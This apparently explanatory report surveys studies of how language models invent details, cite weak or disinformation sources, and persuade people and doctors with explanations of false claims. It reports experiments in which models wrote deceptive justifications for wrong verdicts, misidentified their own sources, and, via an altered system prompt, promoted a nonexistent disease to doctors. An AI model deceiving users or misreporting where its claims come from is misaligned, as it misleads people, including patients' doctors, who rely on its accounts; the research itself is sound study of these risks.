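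Another method uses the model's attention, which takes less computation because the model already calculates it. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from there. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in components called heads. Yan and colleagues' system, ClinTrace, averages the weights across all heads and layers. It matches each new token with the source sentence that received the most attention. If enough tokens in a new sentence match the same source sentence, ClinTrace links the two sentences. For example, if the threshold is half and seven of a new sentence's ten tokens match the fourth sentence of a doctor's notes, ClinTrace links the new sentence to that one.

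Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace with two small models on 3,265 conversations and reports. They scored the links between sentences and their sources from 0 to 100, combining precision and recall. With Qwen3-8B, a general model, links based on the model's attention scored 92 on radiology reports and 88 on conversations. When they asked the model to name its own sources, it scored 29 and 34, barely better than the 27 and 31 from random choice. Bigger models may do better, but these scores are a good reason not to rely on a small model's own account of where a sentence came from.

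The high scores measure how well attention finds support, because the reference answers were the source sentences that Claude Opus 4.6 identified as supporting each summary sentence. They don't prove that attention reveals what the model used, since a passage can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that attention is only correlated with use. Ablation is a more direct test of use, and outsiders can try it on any chatbot by editing the text they paste in, whereas attention weights are available only to people who can run the model.

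Scattered attention can still be a useful warning, because a model that invents a sentence may have no single passage to concentrate on. In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrote in a summary that the doctor had emphasized the need to investigate further, which the doctor never did. That sentence had the lowest attention score in the summary. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medically trained model, holding back the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. By those figures, the sentences held back included about 490 of the 1,150 that were not fully supported and only about 110 that were.

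The signal was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where comparing the wording of the summary and the source worked better. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training. They may be right, but the two models also differ in other ways, and two models are too few to separate the causes.

### Correct citations to weak sources

Citation scores don't measure how good a source is. If a chatbot named Thomas Germain the hot dog champion and linked to his page saying so, it would score 100% for both precision and recall.

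The news study gives many examples from ordinary questions. When Perplexity explained why people hate Tesla, it drew partly on a satirical column without indicating that it was satire. ChatGPT used a Reddit discussion to explain why eastern Germans vote for the AfD party. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Euronews was still reporting the problem the following year, under the headline *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

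A model that follows its sources closely is more likely to repeat their errors than one that answers from memory. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe an earlier test, *ClashEval*, in which models replaced correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. Training models to rely on the pages they cite would improve their citations but could make their answers worse when a page is wrong.

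*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Judging adequacy in medicine requires knowing how the researchers designed the study, who took part, how old the results are and which institution backs them. A small numbered link shows none of this, and it looks the same whether the source is a large trial or a single blog post. Yle's reviewers noticed the same problem in news answers, where personal blogs and social media posts appeared next to established news organizations with no sign of the difference.

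Citing several links can make a thinly sourced claim look even better supported. If three websites copy a disease description from the same preprint, a model can cite all three correctly, but the reader still has only one piece of evidence. DeepTRACE scores source redundancy by counting how many of the listed pages are needed to support all the supported statements in an answer. But a second page that makes the same claims as the first lowers this score whether it copied them or reports what another team found in its own patients.

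## Do people believe a false claim more when a model explains it?

People sometimes believe a false claim more when a model explains it, though the effect is modest. In the clearest experiment, people became more willing to believe false political headlines when an AI system called them true, and an invented explanation increased the effect by almost half. The explanation made no significant difference for trivia. Many studies of trust in chatbots can't isolate the effect of an explanation because they don't show people the same false claim with and without one.

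### Experiments from before chatbots

Extra detail can make a claim seem more probable when it should seem less so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, may be why a made-up disease sounds more credible with a cause and a treatment than without them.

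In another problem from the same paper, the added detail is a reason, which is closer to what chatbots do. Participants read about a man with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked several things he might have done by how likely they were. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee when the description added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes revenge, self-defence and every other reason for the killing, but it also makes the killing easier to imagine.

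Perhaps some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman found that clearer wording reduced the error without removing it. Misreading can't explain the smuggler result, because each participant saw only one version of the killing. The error becomes much rarer when people estimate how many out of 100 people fit each description.

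An explanation can also outlast the evidence for a claim. For *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants wrote down why this might be so. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the case histories, but many participants still believed in the connection. The results suggested that having an explanation was part of the reason. This may be because an explanation, such as that a bold firefighter will reach people sooner, sounds just as plausible without the case histories.

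Those participants showed what is called belief perseverance, but they wrote their own explanations. Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation does less work and may hold on to it less firmly, so the finding is only suggestive about chatbots.

Irrelevant information can make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people descriptions of psychological findings with good or bad explanations, some of which included irrelevant remarks about the brain. The remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to the general public and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues confirmed the effect of irrelevant neuroscience in 2015. But Robert Michael and colleagues reported in 2013 that, across a large series of experiments, adding a brain image to a text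 had little or no effect on how convincing people found it.

Later research by Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) suggests that this effect isn't limited to explanations that mention the brain. People also preferred explanations in other sciences that mentioned a more fundamental field, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The same preference would make the invented mechanism in *MedHallu*, in which aspirin blocks calcium channels in immune cells, more satisfying. However, these studies measured how satisfying people found explanations of results they took to be real, not whether an explanation made people believe a false result.

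It is sometimes reasonable to believe a claim more after hearing an explanation for it. Suppose an expert can find a good explanation for 80% of the true claims in her field but only 40% of the false ones, because the false ones tend to conflict with other things she knows. If you thought a claim had a 50% chance of being true, a good explanation from her should raise that to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%. Now suppose a language model can produce a good explanation for 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones. The same calculation gives 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.95) = 50%, so the model's explanation is no evidence for the claim. People who treat the two explanations alike are applying a habit that works reasonably well with experts.

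### A wrong verdict with and without reasons

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that best isolates the effect of a model's explanation. In it, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. For 289 participants, the feedback was only a verdict that the headline was true or false. For the other 300, it also included an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong.

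GPT-3, which was already old when the paper appeared, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and the beginning of a sentence, such as "This is TRUE because", and it wrote the rest. One false headline reported that Putin had bombed a villa in Ukraine belonging to Biden. GPT-3 wrote that, according to the Moscow Times, at least four bombs had hit a highway by the village where Biden has a villa. The newspaper, the number of bombs and the highway weren't in the headline. Chatbots add the same kind of detail to thinly sourced claims, although here the researchers had asked for an explanation.

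A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32 points, or 45% of the verdict's effect. Wrong verdicts also made people doubt true headlines, and they doubted them more when the verdict came with an explanation.

The extra 0.32 points is statistically significant in the researchers' analysis (p = 0.009), but the p-value overstates the certainty of the result because the analysis treats every rating as independent, even though each person gave 20 of them. The study's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), lists only 11 false headlines, so a couple of unusually persuasive explanations could strongly affect the average. The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant text of the same length. It shows that adding an explanation mattered, but not whether people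 responded to the reasoning, the specific details or simply the extra words.

The same paper makes the bolder claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. People did change their ratings more after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but probably because their ratings had more room to move in that direction. Someone who already rates "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" as definitely false can't lower the rating after an honest explanation, but can raise it after a deceptive one. Danry and colleagues instead suggest that deceptive explanations may have the novelty and emotional appeal of fake news. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the one between verdicts with and without reasons.

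### Did bad logic give the explanations away?

Some of GPT-3's explanations only seemed to support the verdict. For the headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", it described a nationwide bus tour, which doesn't imply that the event was real. The researchers classed such explanations as logically invalid. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about the same size as the average increase in belief from explanations.

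This seems to conflict with an experiment that Danry and colleagues discuss. Ellen Langer and others found that people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even one that explained nothing. But that study was about small favours at a photocopier, where little depends on the quality of the reason. People may be more careful when someone asks them directly whether a headline is true.

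The logic result is shaky, though, because only four of the 11 false headlines had a valid explanation and seven had an invalid one. The headlines in the two groups also differed. One with a valid explanation, that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, is far more believable than Cheney's execution at Guantanamo Bay. Each false headline had only one wrong explanation, so the experiment can't easily separate the effect of an explanation's logic from the effect of the headline's subject. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, which may be useful but wouldn't help much with an invented disease, since it is logical to claim that the disease is genetic and therefore runs in families.

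People who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more when they came with a deceptive explanation. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

### Why trivia was different

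Another 610 people did the same task with trivia instead of headlines. GPT-3 invented details here too. It wrote that an aircraft's black box is black because of a corrosion-proof aluminium paint "commonly known as matte black", and that geneticists call a cross between a horse and a zebra a "Hobra". But explanations like these didn't make wrong verdicts significantly more convincing. The preprint reports this result, while the main results of the 2025 paper cover only the headlines.

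Danry and colleagues suspect that people readily accept trivia without an explanation because little depends on whether it's true. Participants also reported knowing less about the false trivia than about the headlines. Hardly anyone has an opinion about hybrid zebras, but most Americans have some opinion about whether Michelle Obama has filed for divorce, which can make them doubt a verdict given without an explanation.

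A user who asks about an obscure disease probably knows nothing about it, as with trivia, but the answer may matter a great deal. If explanations were unnecessary in the trivia task because people lacked knowledge, a model could convince the user that the disease exists without adding a cause or a treatment. If they were unnecessary because the stakes were low, adding these details would do more to convince the user. The experiment can't show which reason is correct.

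### Longer answers make people more confident

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) also included a condition without reasons. Each of the 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others were trivia questions. The models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

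In the main comparison, 179 people saw answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one between 24 and 34. Answers without an explanation gave only the answer and the confidence statement, in about nine words.

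People trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and trusted those with long explanations most. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit there being a difference with how well they fit there being none. Researchers usually regard a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence. It was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short explanations against none.

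The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, so the long explanations must have raised their confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones.

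This is good evidence that an explanation can inflate confidence in a wrong answer. It seems to conflict with the null result for trivia, but the studies used different measures. Danry and colleagues asked whether a statement was true, while Steyvers and colleagues asked how reliable an answer was and combined academic questions with trivia when comparing explanation lengths. Their participants also had no other source's verdict to compare with the answer, and most lacked the knowledge to check it. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

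People gave much lower estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". The researchers then analyzed only the ratings where this wording matched the probability that the model had computed for its answer. These estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People's own multiple-choice answers didn't improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

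### The false trust study

False trust is the share of the answers users judge correct that are wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured it using hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

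The study assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Two others also saw the model's intermediate reasoning, one in full and the other as a summary. For the last two groups, a related model, DeepSeek V3, wrote either an argument that the answer was correct or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
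|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But in their figures, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. That knowledge was equally limited in every condition, though, so the better reading is that all kinds of explanation reduced false trust a little.

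False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as happened with the argument for the answer. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw the argument would accept 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so false trust would be 58 ÷ (74 + 58) = 43.9%. With no explanation, they would accept 60.4 and 54.2, so it would be 54.2 ÷ (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%. The argument therefore leads people to accept about four more wrong answers but also about 14 more right ones. A user who only wants to avoid false beliefs would be slightly worse off with it, but one who also wants to learn true things would probably be better off.

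Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven points between two conditions. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 3.8 points, from 54.2% to 58.0%, so the study gives hardly any evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong answers.

### Explanations that argue both sides

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, 7.3 percentage points fewer than people who saw only the answer. They also accepted 7.3 points more right answers, and no other condition clearly improved both. Seeing both sides plausibly helps because a one-sided argument leaves out weaknesses that some people couldn't find alone.

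But with so few participants, chance could produce an improvement this large. Full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, false trust was slightly lower with full reasoning (43.9%) than with arguments on both sides (45.9%). That group is the most like someone who asks about an unfamiliar disease. DeepSeek V3 may also have sometimes found a real error in R1's answer, in which case the benefit would come from a second model checking the work rather than from the two-sided format.

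In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues compared people who checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations with people who used search results. Those who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Giving them arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance but didn't make them significantly more accurate than people with search results.

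Users may not prefer the format that serves them best. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted the most wrong answers when shown one-sided arguments, yet they found these arguments helpful for 83.0% of answers, compared with 72.4% for two-sided arguments and 56.5% for the full reasoning. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to write one-sided arguments.

### Trusting the assistant

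Other experiments measure trust in a chatbot without isolating the effect of an explanation on a false claim. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined that they were reporters choosing a headline with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they rated suggestions one at a time, explanations made no significant difference, and trust averaged close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they put those with explanations above those without. They also ranked suggestions with deliberately false explanations below those with ordinary explanations, but this difference disappeared when they saw the suggestions one at a time.

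The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the suggestion without one began by stating that the model had thought carefully. Some participants said such remarks reduced their trust, so they may have marked the suggestion down for the remark rather than for the missing explanation. The study is also weak evidence about belief, because a headline suggestion can't be false. Its more useful result is that people who saw only one answer, as chatbot users normally do, trusted nearly everything.

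A chatbot's tone can have its own effect on whether people believe a false claim. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 adults false health information from a chatbot, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Half of the design varied the chatbot's style. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the more conversational version made small talk, remembered earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter. The other version lacked these features but followed the same script, with the same false claims.

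People trusted the conversational version more. They were less inclined to see it as mechanical and incapable of judgment, though they didn't think it was more accurate. The experiment shows that style affects trust, but it can't show whether elaboration does, because every participant saw the false claims and the amount of explanation didn't vary. In real chatbots the two often go together, since friendly answers tend to be longer.

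The study also tested whether people could protect themselves by checking the information. Some participants had no way to check, some saw a warning, some had to press a button to check, and some could choose whether to press it. The warning alone had little effect, but people who checked the information found it less credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, quotes Sundar as calling verification "a useful antidote". The group that had to check is better evidence for this, because people who chose to check may already have been more sceptical. When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did it, which is probably a larger share than would check at home, where it takes longer than pressing a button.

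### When explanations help

An explanation can correct a false belief as well as support one. In an experiment by Zhang (2025), people discussed a health misconception they held with a language model over three rounds. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 47% and their confidence in it by 37%. A control group discussed AI ethics in education instead. That group wasn't simply told that the belief was wrong, so part of the change may have come from learning this rather than from the explanation.

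Good explanations don't always help, even when the model is mostly right. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), researchers showed people ChatGPT 3.5's checks of political headlines. ChatGPT recognized most of the false headlines, but its checks did not make people better overall at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when it was unsure. The last result seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Perhaps someone who expects a headline to be false takes "I'm not sure" as some evidence that it's true.

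Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), whose study Palod and colleagues summarize, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the answer came with sources.

An answer with invented details often lacks this signal because the details tend to fit together. Readers who have learned to look for contradictions may even trust such an answer more than an honest one that reports conflicting evidence. Sources can mislead readers in the same way if the linked pages don't support the claim.

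Questions may work better than explanations. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier study of their own in which an AI system turned its explanation into a question for the user. People identified flawed arguments better with these questions than with ordinary explanations, even though the explanations came from a system that was always correct. Danry and colleagues also cite research in which making people think before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance on advice about food choices. Users found this more demanding, which may be why few chatbots do it.

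### How much of this carries over to ordinary use?

Several features of these experiments probably exaggerate the effect of explanations. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write five explanations of each kind for a headline and kept those that ranked highest for relevance and lack of repetition. Participants in most of the studies had no practical way to look anything up, whereas in ordinary use someone who doubts an answer can search the web or ask a friend.

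Other features work in the opposite direction. An experimenter who asks whether a statement is true invites people to doubt it, and chatbot users are seldom asked this. In the headline and exam studies, about half of what the AI system told people was wrong, which gave attentive participants a reason to distrust it. Chatbots answer common questions correctly much more often, so their users have more reason to trust them and less practice at noticing errors. Newer models also write far better explanations than GPT-3 did, though they can also refuse to defend a false claim.

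It is therefore hard to say whether the effect outside the laboratory is larger or smaller than 0.32 points on a five-point scale. It is more certain that an effect exists, because two studies that each included a version without reasons found it, across political headlines and exam and trivia questions. Explanations may matter most to people who would otherwise have doubts, which would fit the null results, though this is only a guess made after seeing them. People who already accept whatever the chatbot writes, like the reporters in Sharma and colleagues' study, would have little confidence left to gain.

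If the guess is right, the main danger of elaboration may be that it adds further false beliefs, rather than that it makes people believe the original claim. A user who knows nothing about a disease may accept that it exists after one sentence, and then also believe the added cause and treatment. The false belief about treatment is the most likely to lead to harm. None of these experiments asked participants whether they believed the added details. Danry and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate how believable each detail was. Their materials were also unlike most thinly sourced claims. A test in which doctors read about an invented brain disease is a closer comparison.

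The experiments also measured beliefs within a single session and did not test whether those beliefs survive a later correction. The firefighter study gives some reason to think that a belief would survive better if it came with an explanation. Someone who was told by Gemini in 2024 that blue light causes bixonimania might accept that the disease was a hoax and still think that screens are bad for the eyelids.

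## Are doctors misled by what a model invents?

A model's inventions can mislead doctors, especially those who are new to a specialty. In a French experiment from August 2026, 18 of 41 doctors included a nonexistent brain disease among their possible diagnoses, though most of them still put the correct disease first. No doctor with more than six months of training in reading brain scans listed it. Experience seems to protect doctors much less when a model's wrong advice contains nothing unfamiliar.

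### An invented brain disease

For *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues invented a disease, neurocadmiumatosis. According to a Japanese news report on the study, 山下's *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* (2026), they changed a diagnostic assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so that the assistant named neurocadmiumatosis as the most likely diagnosis. Doctors, some at medical institutions and others online, then used the assistant to diagnose brain MRI cases. Each doctor wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain what the scan shows.

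The invented disease appeared on 18 of the 41 lists (44%). All 18 came from the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, and none came from the 15 with more. If training made no difference, all 18 would fall in the less experienced group by chance only about once in 130,000 tries. But with only 15 doctors in the more experienced group, the true rate among such doctors could still be as high as one in five.

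Fifteen of the 18 were only partly fooled, ranking the correct diagnosis first and the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in neurocadmiumatosis was 37%, against 80% for their first choice. Some may have listed it only because they didn't want to rule out the assistant's top diagnosis. Still, 37% is high for a disease that doesn't exist, and it might be enough for a doctor to order a pointless test for cadmium.

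The researchers planted the disease, so the 44% doesn't show how often models mislead doctors in practice. In the Mount Sinai vignettes, models picked up fake details from a doctor's prompt. Le Guellec and colleagues measured the next step, in which a doctor picks up a fake detail from a model. For this to affect a real patient, the model would have to produce a false detail and the doctor would then have to accept it.

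### Did the name or the explanation persuade them?

The experiment can't show whether doctors are misled by what a model invents. 山下 describes no group of doctors who saw only the disease's name, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of anything the assistant wrote about the disease. The assistant also ranked the disease first, which may have persuaded some doctors by itself.

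The name alone could have convinced trainees that the disease was real. It suggests a build-up of cadmium, a toxic metal, in the nervous system, and doctors know of real disorders in which copper or iron builds up in the brain. Trainees often come across unfamiliar names that turn out to be real diseases, so they could understandably assume that this is another one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that explanations matter too. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that model-written explanations made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that doctors deferred to a model particularly strongly when they read its explanation before thinking about the case themselves. *Do I Trust the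 AI?* (2026) concludes from doctors' own accounts that they are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. Doctors could mistake an invented mechanism for such a justification.

None of this involved a made-up disease. In experiments with the general public, explanations made false headlines more convincing but did not have that effect on false trivia. Researchers could test whether invented details mislead doctors by showing some doctors only the word "neurocadmiumatosis" and others the word with a cause and typical scan findings, while varying its place on the assistant's list. If both groups listed the disease equally often, the details would not be what misleads doctors into believing it exists.

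### The same help made them more accurate

The assistant that promoted a fake disease, neurocadmiumatosis, also improved the doctors' diagnoses. Their overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61% after they consulted it, and those who accepted the fake disease improved at least as much as those who rejected it. A hospital that measured only whether the first diagnosis on the list was right could miss the fake disease, because it was usually lower down.

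Some of the gain may have come from looking at the cases a second time. The same doubt applies to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that used a model's own errors instead of planted ones. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

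| Doctor's answer alone | Right after seeing CORA's | Wrong after seeing CORA's |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The doctors corrected nearly five mistakes for every new one they made. CORA's answer was wrong in 17 of the 23 cases where a doctor changed a correct answer to a wrong one. CORA was right in the other six, so those mistakes must have had another cause.

Before making a final choice, the doctors rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. This rating strongly predicted whether they would give up a correct answer for a wrong one. They switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged its citations more generously.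 Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that separating cause from effect would require varying the quality of the citations.

Trusting an answer with a supportive citation was sensible overall. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the citation supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the rest.

Other trials have found smaller benefits or none. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

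### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically.

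In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors didn't have to read the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

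| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These effects are large and probably understate the harm in the cases with errors, because each average also includes three cases with sound advice and doctors who never looked at the advice. If the errors didn't affect the three cases with sound advice, the gap in the other three was about twice the average gap.

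The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that doctors could still be misled after it. The planted errors were also a broader category than invented content, since a recommendation can be wrong without mentioning anything that doesn't exist.

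Doctors follow bad advice from people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

### What experience protects against

The perfect record of the 15 more experienced doctors in the French study is unusual. The same paper on medical imaging describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked. For 12 of the mammograms, a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. The drop was smaller among very experienced ones, but still went from 82.3% to 45.5%.

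The difference probably comes from the type of error. After a year of neuroradiology, a doctor has probably heard of most diseases that show up on a brain scan and may notice an unfamiliar name. A wrong mammogram category is still a real category, and telling it from the right one takes judgment. The more experienced doctors in the French study may also have been so sure of the correct diagnosis that they didn't need an alternative. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

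If the first explanation is right, experienced doctors are most at risk from inventions that contain no unfamiliar name, such as a false success rate for a real drug. Invented details about a patient could be even harder to spot, because doctors can't know from their training what is in a particular patient's record.

### A real finding that looked invented

A general practitioner in Shenzhen with over 30 years of experience encountered the reverse of this problem. He co-wrote *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026). For three months he kept notes on his use of an assistant built into his hospital's office software. He understood the assistant to be based on DeepSeek.

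In the most serious of the three cases, the assistant gave antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, as the most likely diagnosis. Specialists instead supported acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, and the patient received steroids for it. When the doctor later uploaded more records, the assistant cited an MRI finding as evidence for its answer: "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1", a bright area at one level of the spine. The doctor didn't remember this from the radiology reports and took it for a hallucination, but when he searched the records, he found similar wording in a neurologist's note.

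By the usual definition, the answer was faithful to its source, at least on this point, but it didn't identify that source. Sun and Sun warn that the same omission can make a model's guess look like a fact from the chart, which is a more dangerous mistake, though none of their three cases clearly documents it. A doctor also needs to know whether he is reading a neurologist's remark or a radiologist's report to decide how much weight to give it.

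In another case, the assistant contradicted itself about whether a drug was safe for a teenager with an inherited enzyme deficiency. The doctor looked the drug up in a reference work he trusted. The MRI finding was harder to check, and he had to reread reports and search through notes. He also consulted outside specialists about the disputed diagnosis. The authors found that this checking took time and drew his attention away from the patient's illness. These are one doctor's selected cases, so they can't show how common such problems are.

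### Experience against the clock

Time pressure matters less for an invented disease than for an invented finding. Anyone who doubts neurocadmiumatosis can search for it in a few seconds, but tracing one phrase through a long hospital record is much harder to fit into a working day. According to *The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken* (2026), radiologists have about 11 minutes to read a brain MRI and dictate the report. The imaging paper that describes the mammogram test notes that automation bias increases as checking becomes more complex.

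None of these experiments varied how much time doctors had, so they can't show how much rushing weakens the protection that experience gives. But lack of time can't be the whole problem. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could use other sources, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. Using a model can also take time. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to finish them.

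Doctors also have to feel some doubt before they check anything. The Shenzhen doctor searched the records because he disagreed with the assistant and didn't recognize the phrase. He might not have checked an invented finding that supported his own diagnosis. Doctors' confidence may also rise faster than their accuracy. In a trial of Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic tool based on a language model, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% while average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, according to the medical news site RheumNow. The control group showed the same pattern, so the tool may not be the cause.

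Experience helps here because doctors learn which statements to doubt. A trainee who looked up every unfamiliar disease would catch neurocadmiumatosis, but would also spend a lot of time confirming that real diseases exist.

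## What makes models add less?

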